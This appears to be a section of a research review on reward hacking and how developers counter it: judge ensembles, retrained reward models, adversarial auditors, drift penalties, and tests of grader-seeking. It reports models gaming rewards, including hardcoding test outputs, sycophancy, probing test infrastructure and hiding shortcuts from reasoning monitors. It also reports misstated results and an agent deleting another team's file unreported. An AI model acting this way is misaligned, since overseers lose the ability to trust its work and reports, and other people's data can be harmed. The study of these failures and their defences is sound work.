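Lean, a proof-checking language, can establish that a mathematical proof is correct but not that it is clear or well organised. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested six AI judges on 218 pieces of Lean code from proposed additions to a shared library of proofs. Reviewers had sent the first version of each back for changes and accepted a later one. The judges preferred the accepted version between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time. Developers could therefore use Lean to reject incorrect proofs and an AI judge to choose among the rest, so that a mistake by the judge could let in a poorly written proof but not an incorrect one.

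Fiction has no equivalent of Lean. A rule that looks for the word "spy" could have rejected the QDAIF story that left out the spy, but a generator could satisfy that rule by mentioning a spy once. No rule can decide whether the plot is interesting or the ending is moving. Literary merit is a matter of opinion, so the closest thing to an independent check is to have people read the stories without knowing which system wrote them.

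## Combining judges, retraining them and penalising exploits

When no program can test the outputs and people can't read them all, the reward has to come from a judge. Developers can still make the judge harder to exploit, limit how far the system optimises the judge's scores, or train the generator not to exploit the judge.

### Averages, minimums and disagreement

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges into one reward. Suppose two judges each give an ordinary tap draft 6 points. Other drafts are no better but contain the false claim about a licensed plumber, and any judge fooled by it gives them 2 extra points. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

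| Combined reward | No false claim (6 and 6) | Claim fools one judge (8 and 6) | Claim fools both (8 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Minimum | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Average minus the gap between the scores | 6 | 5 | 8 |

When only one of two judges gives a false claim an undeserved bonus, averaging their scores halves the bonus, but a response with the claim still scores higher than an equally good one without it. GRPO can even cancel the halving, because it scales up small differences in reward. Taking the lower score removes the bonus, and subtracting the gap between the two scores turns it into a penalty. All three methods fail if both judges reward the claim.

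The same is true of yes-or-no verdicts. If two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad drafts, and a draft passes only if both accept it, 1% of bad drafts pass when the judges' mistakes are unrelated. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, 4.5% pass, and with identical mistakes 10% pass, the same as with one judge. Requiring both judges to accept a draft also means that more good drafts are rejected. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts, the pair rejects 19% when their mistakes are unrelated.

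Combining judges with different flaws makes an exploit take longer to find but doesn't rule it out. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a phrase that fools the first judge, and one in a hundred contains a different phrase that fools the second. If the phrases occur independently, one draft in 10,000 has both. Under the minimum rule, the best of 100 drafts has about a 1% chance of exploiting both judges, but the best of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Reinforcement learning finds both phrases more easily if the judges' scores are averaged. The generator can then learn one phrase for a reward of 7 and add the other later, whereas under the minimum rule neither phrase raises the reward by itself.

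Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble make similar mistakes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks in which it could see the tests and cheat, for instance by writing the expected outputs into its code. It cheated in 56.9% of cases when trained with one reward model and 40.6% with an average of several, compared with 3.8% before reinforcement learning.

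### Using confidence and dropping disputed scores

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried ensembles in rubric training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with each of five judges, then with two pairs of judges. Their method, RaRE, uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5, not just the rating it gives:

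- expected rating = sum of each rating × its probability
- confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the ratings)
- reward = average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence, ÷ 5

For example, suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, so its expected rating is 4 and its confidence is 1. The other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its confidence is 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83, which gives a reward of 0.77. A plain average would be 3.5.

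RaRE also measures disagreement:

disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) ÷ (top of the scale − 1)

When the judges' disagreement over a response exceeds a threshold, the system replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages it. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a gap of 1.2 points on a five-point scale.

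| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed scores | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and without disputed scores | 0.364 |

Training with Gemini alone gave 0.296 and with DeepSeek alone 0.338. Averaging the two judges was worse than using DeepSeek alone, but dropping the roughly 5% of responses on which they disagreed most improved the result.

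GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also one of the two training judges behind the best result, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair doesn't have this problem, but its lead over the best single judge is only 0.008. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for training with the best single judge. The test used half of the set's 198 questions, so the lead is less than one question per run.

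Neither part of the method detects a mistake that the judges share. A judge that gives a bad answer a 5 with complete confidence gets full weight, and two judges that both overrate an answer don't disagree. The judges may, for example, share a preference for long answers. On a subset of HealthBench, the model's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training, depending on which of four judges was used.

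### Retraining a judge on its own mistakes

Developers can instead look for outputs that a judge scores wrongly and train it to score them correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, starts from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other:

1. Train one model to write responses of the preferred kind and another to write the rejected kind, by swapping the labels.
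2. Have the second model write a response word by word. At each step, take its most likely next words and choose one that raises the reward model's score, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a bad response with a high score.
3. Do the reverse with the first model to produce a good response with a low score.
4. Keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair.
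5. Add these cases to the training data with the right order, and train a new reward model.

The search covers only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, which is about 2,100 of the 42,537 pairs in one of the two datasets. Earlier work had suggested that such pairs influence a reward model the most.

Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, and were about as accurate on unaltered text. Policies trained with these models also kept their quality.

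The search's main advantage over the audits of answer-checking judges is that it needs no list of known flaws. But it relies on a model trained on swapped labels to write bad responses. If that model happens to write a good one, the new reward model learns to give good responses lower scores. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the responses were of the intended kind, and suggest that people could relabel them. They present REFORM as a defence to combine with others, not as a complete solution.

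### Training an attacker and a detector together

REFORM's search stays close to the text its two models would normally write. Beigi and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the Hacker, to find exploits in a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learned to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing a score. The Hacker was rewarded for high scores and for avoiding detection.

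A high score from the Hacker isn't always an exploit, so the system needs a way to pick suspicious examples:

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

Excess reward is the Hacker's score minus the score of the response people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. If the preferred response scores 5, the rejected one 3 and the Hacker's 9, the excess is 2. Alignment measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, based on their activations. With an excess of 2, the suspicion is 0.2 if the alignment is 0.9, and 1.6 if the alignment is 0.2.

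The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward for an ordinary policy:

adjusted reward = reward × (probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ at 1, a response that scores 10 but has a 10% chance of being genuine gets 1, while one that scores 7 and has a 90% chance gets 6.3. The formula works only with positive scores, because multiplying −4 by 0.1 gives −0.4, which would raise the suspected exploit's score. A developer whose reward model gives negative scores would have to shift them above zero first.

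The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, and the last column is the share of programming problems it solved on tests it hadn't seen.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| One reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
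| One reward model with a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained where an ensemble disagrees | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's examples | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The two retrained reward models differ in how the researchers found the training examples. One method selects responses on which reward models disagree, so it misses exploits that work on all of them. Beigi and colleagues think this is why it performed so much worse than the Auditor. Retraining on the Hacker's examples led to less exploitation, but the policy still cheated on almost a third of the programming tasks.

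Among the trained versions, the Auditor scored best on every measure except helpfulness, where training with one reward model and no safeguards scored slightly higher. The same was true for Llama-2-7B, but for Qwen-2.5-7B the Auditor also scored best on helpfulness. GPT-4 decided which code counted as cheating, so the 18.4% cheating figure itself depends on an AI judge. The share of problems solved, which doesn't depend on that judge, rose only from 37.1% to 38.4%. The Auditor therefore mainly reduced cheating, with a small gain in real ability.

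Exploits also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to cheat on code became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded that. An Auditor trained on one task also helped suppress exploits in others.

### Whether new exploits replace the old ones

When researchers blocked the first exploit in an answer-checking judge, generators found another, so a retrained judge may simply have different flaws. Beigi and colleagues assumed that the Hacker would keep finding new exploits, so they designed the Auditor to resume learning whenever the Hacker starts to evade it. A store of earlier exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

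That contest ends before the ordinary policy's training begins. The Auditor is then fixed, and the policy optimises both the Auditor's verdict and the reward model's score. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because it has already faced a model trained to evade it. This is reasonable for a run of similar length, but a longer run or a more capable policy could find exploits that the Hacker missed. Even with the Auditor, cheating on code was nearly five times as common after reinforcement learning as before.

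The four alterations used to test REFORM were also chosen in advance. The results show that the retrained model handles misspellings better, but a new search for exploits might find other weaknesses.

Researchers could measure progress by training a new attacker after each round of retraining, with the same computing budget, and having people check its highest-scoring outputs. If the attacker takes 100 steps to find an exploit after the first round, 400 after the second and 1,600 after the third, retraining is making exploitation harder. If it takes about 100 steps each time, retraining is only changing which exploits work.

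### What it costs to optimise less

A drift penalty, usually based on KL divergence, lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. Developers can use it without knowing the judge's flaws, but it penalises improvements as well as exploits.

Suppose one tap draft in a hundred contains the false plumber claim, which earns two extra points, and all the other drafts score the same. By the penalty formula given earlier, the policy would make the claim almost every time with a penalty strength of 0.1, 36% of the time with 0.5 and 7% with 1. Now suppose the two points instead reward useful advice on choosing the right washer, which also appears in one draft in a hundred. The percentages are the same, so a penalty strong enough to limit the false claim to 7% of drafts also limits the useful advice to 7%.

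The results for Llama-3.1-8B show this trade-off. Compared with training without a penalty, the drift penalty prevented 41% of the rise in sycophancy but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness, which a developer might accept. The trade-off was poor on programming tasks, where the penalty prevented 25% of the rise in cheating but also 42% of the gain in problems solved.

Another way to limit change is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used it with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answers averaged 1,629 characters instead of 3,869, and the score barely changed (0.295 against 0.296). With an ensemble, however, LoRA lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.295.

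Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and ends training before quality falls. It saves computing time, but the developer needs a trusted measure of quality throughout the run. In the medical rubric training described earlier, stopping at step 200 would have kept the policy trained with a weak judge at its peak quality, but the policy trained with a stronger judge had exceeded that quality by step 450.

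When a judge has several flaws, there may be no good point at which to stop training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases on HealthBench, exploitation of the tone bias began almost 400 steps before exploitation of the self-praise bias. If one judge had both biases, a developer would have to give up most of the training to avoid exploitation of the tone bias. By the time exploitation of the self-praise bias began, the policy would already be ending many of its responses with reassuring lines.

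### Penalising exploits that developers can see

Penalties work best when they apply to something a program can measure exactly and the generator can't disguise, such as length. Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini, and the average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815 while the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Other penalties have backfired, such as the formatting penalty that made Nagori's models copy more.

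Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning is riskier. Developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model plans to take a shortcut. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average and a shortcut earns 1, and a monitor subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The penalty reduces the reward for an openly planned shortcut to 0.2, less than for an honest attempt, but a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns 1.

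Google made this mistake by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone who relied on the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them, which a monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

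Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The evidence comes from an accident in a single run, not a controlled experiment, but the change was large and has a simple explanation, so the policy is sensible. Developers can still penalise the shortcut itself when they have evidence from the model's actions, such as a record of which files it opened.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a good substitute. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models didn't reliably admit to them, and in more than half of cases they didn't call the behaviour wrong. Some may have misunderstood what the task allowed.

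### Exploits written into a prompt

Reinforcement learning stores what it learns in billions of weights that people can't read directly. A system can instead keep the weights fixed and optimise the model's instructions, so any exploit it finds has to appear in readable text. In the compliance work described earlier, for instance, the optimiser raised its score by adding an instruction for the agent to open every explanation with a standard passage.

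Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared the two approaches in three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward for those questions went to the hinted answer.
- Conversations about delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreement with users who trusted AI, but reasonable answers for sceptical users.
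- Word chains, in which each pair of neighbouring words had to belong to a common phrase. The model had to criticise its own answer, and a judge that read the criticism could then mark the answer down.

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, an existing optimiser. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does the task, and a stronger one reads its attempts and scores, then rewrites the instructions. If a revision raises the average score on the same batch of tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the starting points for later revisions from the candidates that did best on at least one validation task. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning.

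When a system exploited the reward often, the optimised instructions usually described the exploit in detail, while the trained model's written reasoning mentioned it in passing or not at all. After another language model removed the passages about the exploit from the instructions, the flawed reward fell, the true reward rose and exploitation became less common.

The tasks favoured prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without writing any reasoning. Most runs also told the optimiser to look for exploits, although additional tests suggest that the instructions were still easier to monitor when it wasn't told to. In the main experiments, the model that cleaned up the instructions was told which exploit to remove. A developer who doesn't know the exploit might overlook a harmless-looking line such as "use precise technical vocabulary", which could be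 good advice or a way to exploit the judge.

Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts at the tasks as prompt optimisation before its results levelled off, but it could reach higher rewards. Biddulph and Carroll therefore suggest using prompt optimisation to search for flaws in a reward before training on it. This is probably its best use, since a developer can fix the flaws before they affect the model's weights.

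### Models that cheat less

Developers can also try to make the generator less inclined to exploit the judge's flaws. Telling it not to cheat only partly helps. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, they cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instruction, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more than before, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

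Some of the newest models rarely cheat in tests of this kind. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its late 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

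Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

These results are encouraging for people who use such agents, but they don't measure how a policy behaves when thousands of training steps reward it for scoring well with a flawed judge. They also can't show what the developers changed to get the low rates.

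The rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, but in tests by peralice, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. In most environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs, but some of its reports gave numbers that didn't match its code. It also exploited a public benchmark task whose flaw wasn't meant as a trap.

### Following the designers or the grader

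A model might avoid cheating because training made it honest, or because it learned that graders currently reward honesty. Both kinds of model would get the same score on a test of cheating, but they might behave differently with another grader or none.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

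grader gap = share of code in the style when graders prefer it − share when the other authority prefers it

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 25%, the gap is 45 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The comparison needs another authority because a model that read only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

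Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap grew over the run, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. In a test where finishing a task required breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended strongly on whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or completion, much more than the early version's did.

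The researchers checked the measure on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained the same way changed far less, which matched its trainers' impression that it had learned to exploit rewards only weakly.

A model can learn one exploit, such as skipping difficult tests, without learning to follow graders in general. A model that does follow graders closely will behave well if they reward good behaviour, but its behaviour can mislead developers, because penalising an exploit may only teach it what the grader penalises. The o3 results come from a single run without safety training, so they don't show whether the newest models follow graders this closely.

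Repeating the experiment on the models with the lowest cheating rates would help to answer that question. One copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could learn from invented documents that graders reward finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy could learn that graders reward honesty while the leadership demands finished tasks by any means. If both copies still cheated in about 1% of runs, the low rate would not depend on what the model expects graders to reward, whereas a rate of 30% in the first copy would mean that it does.
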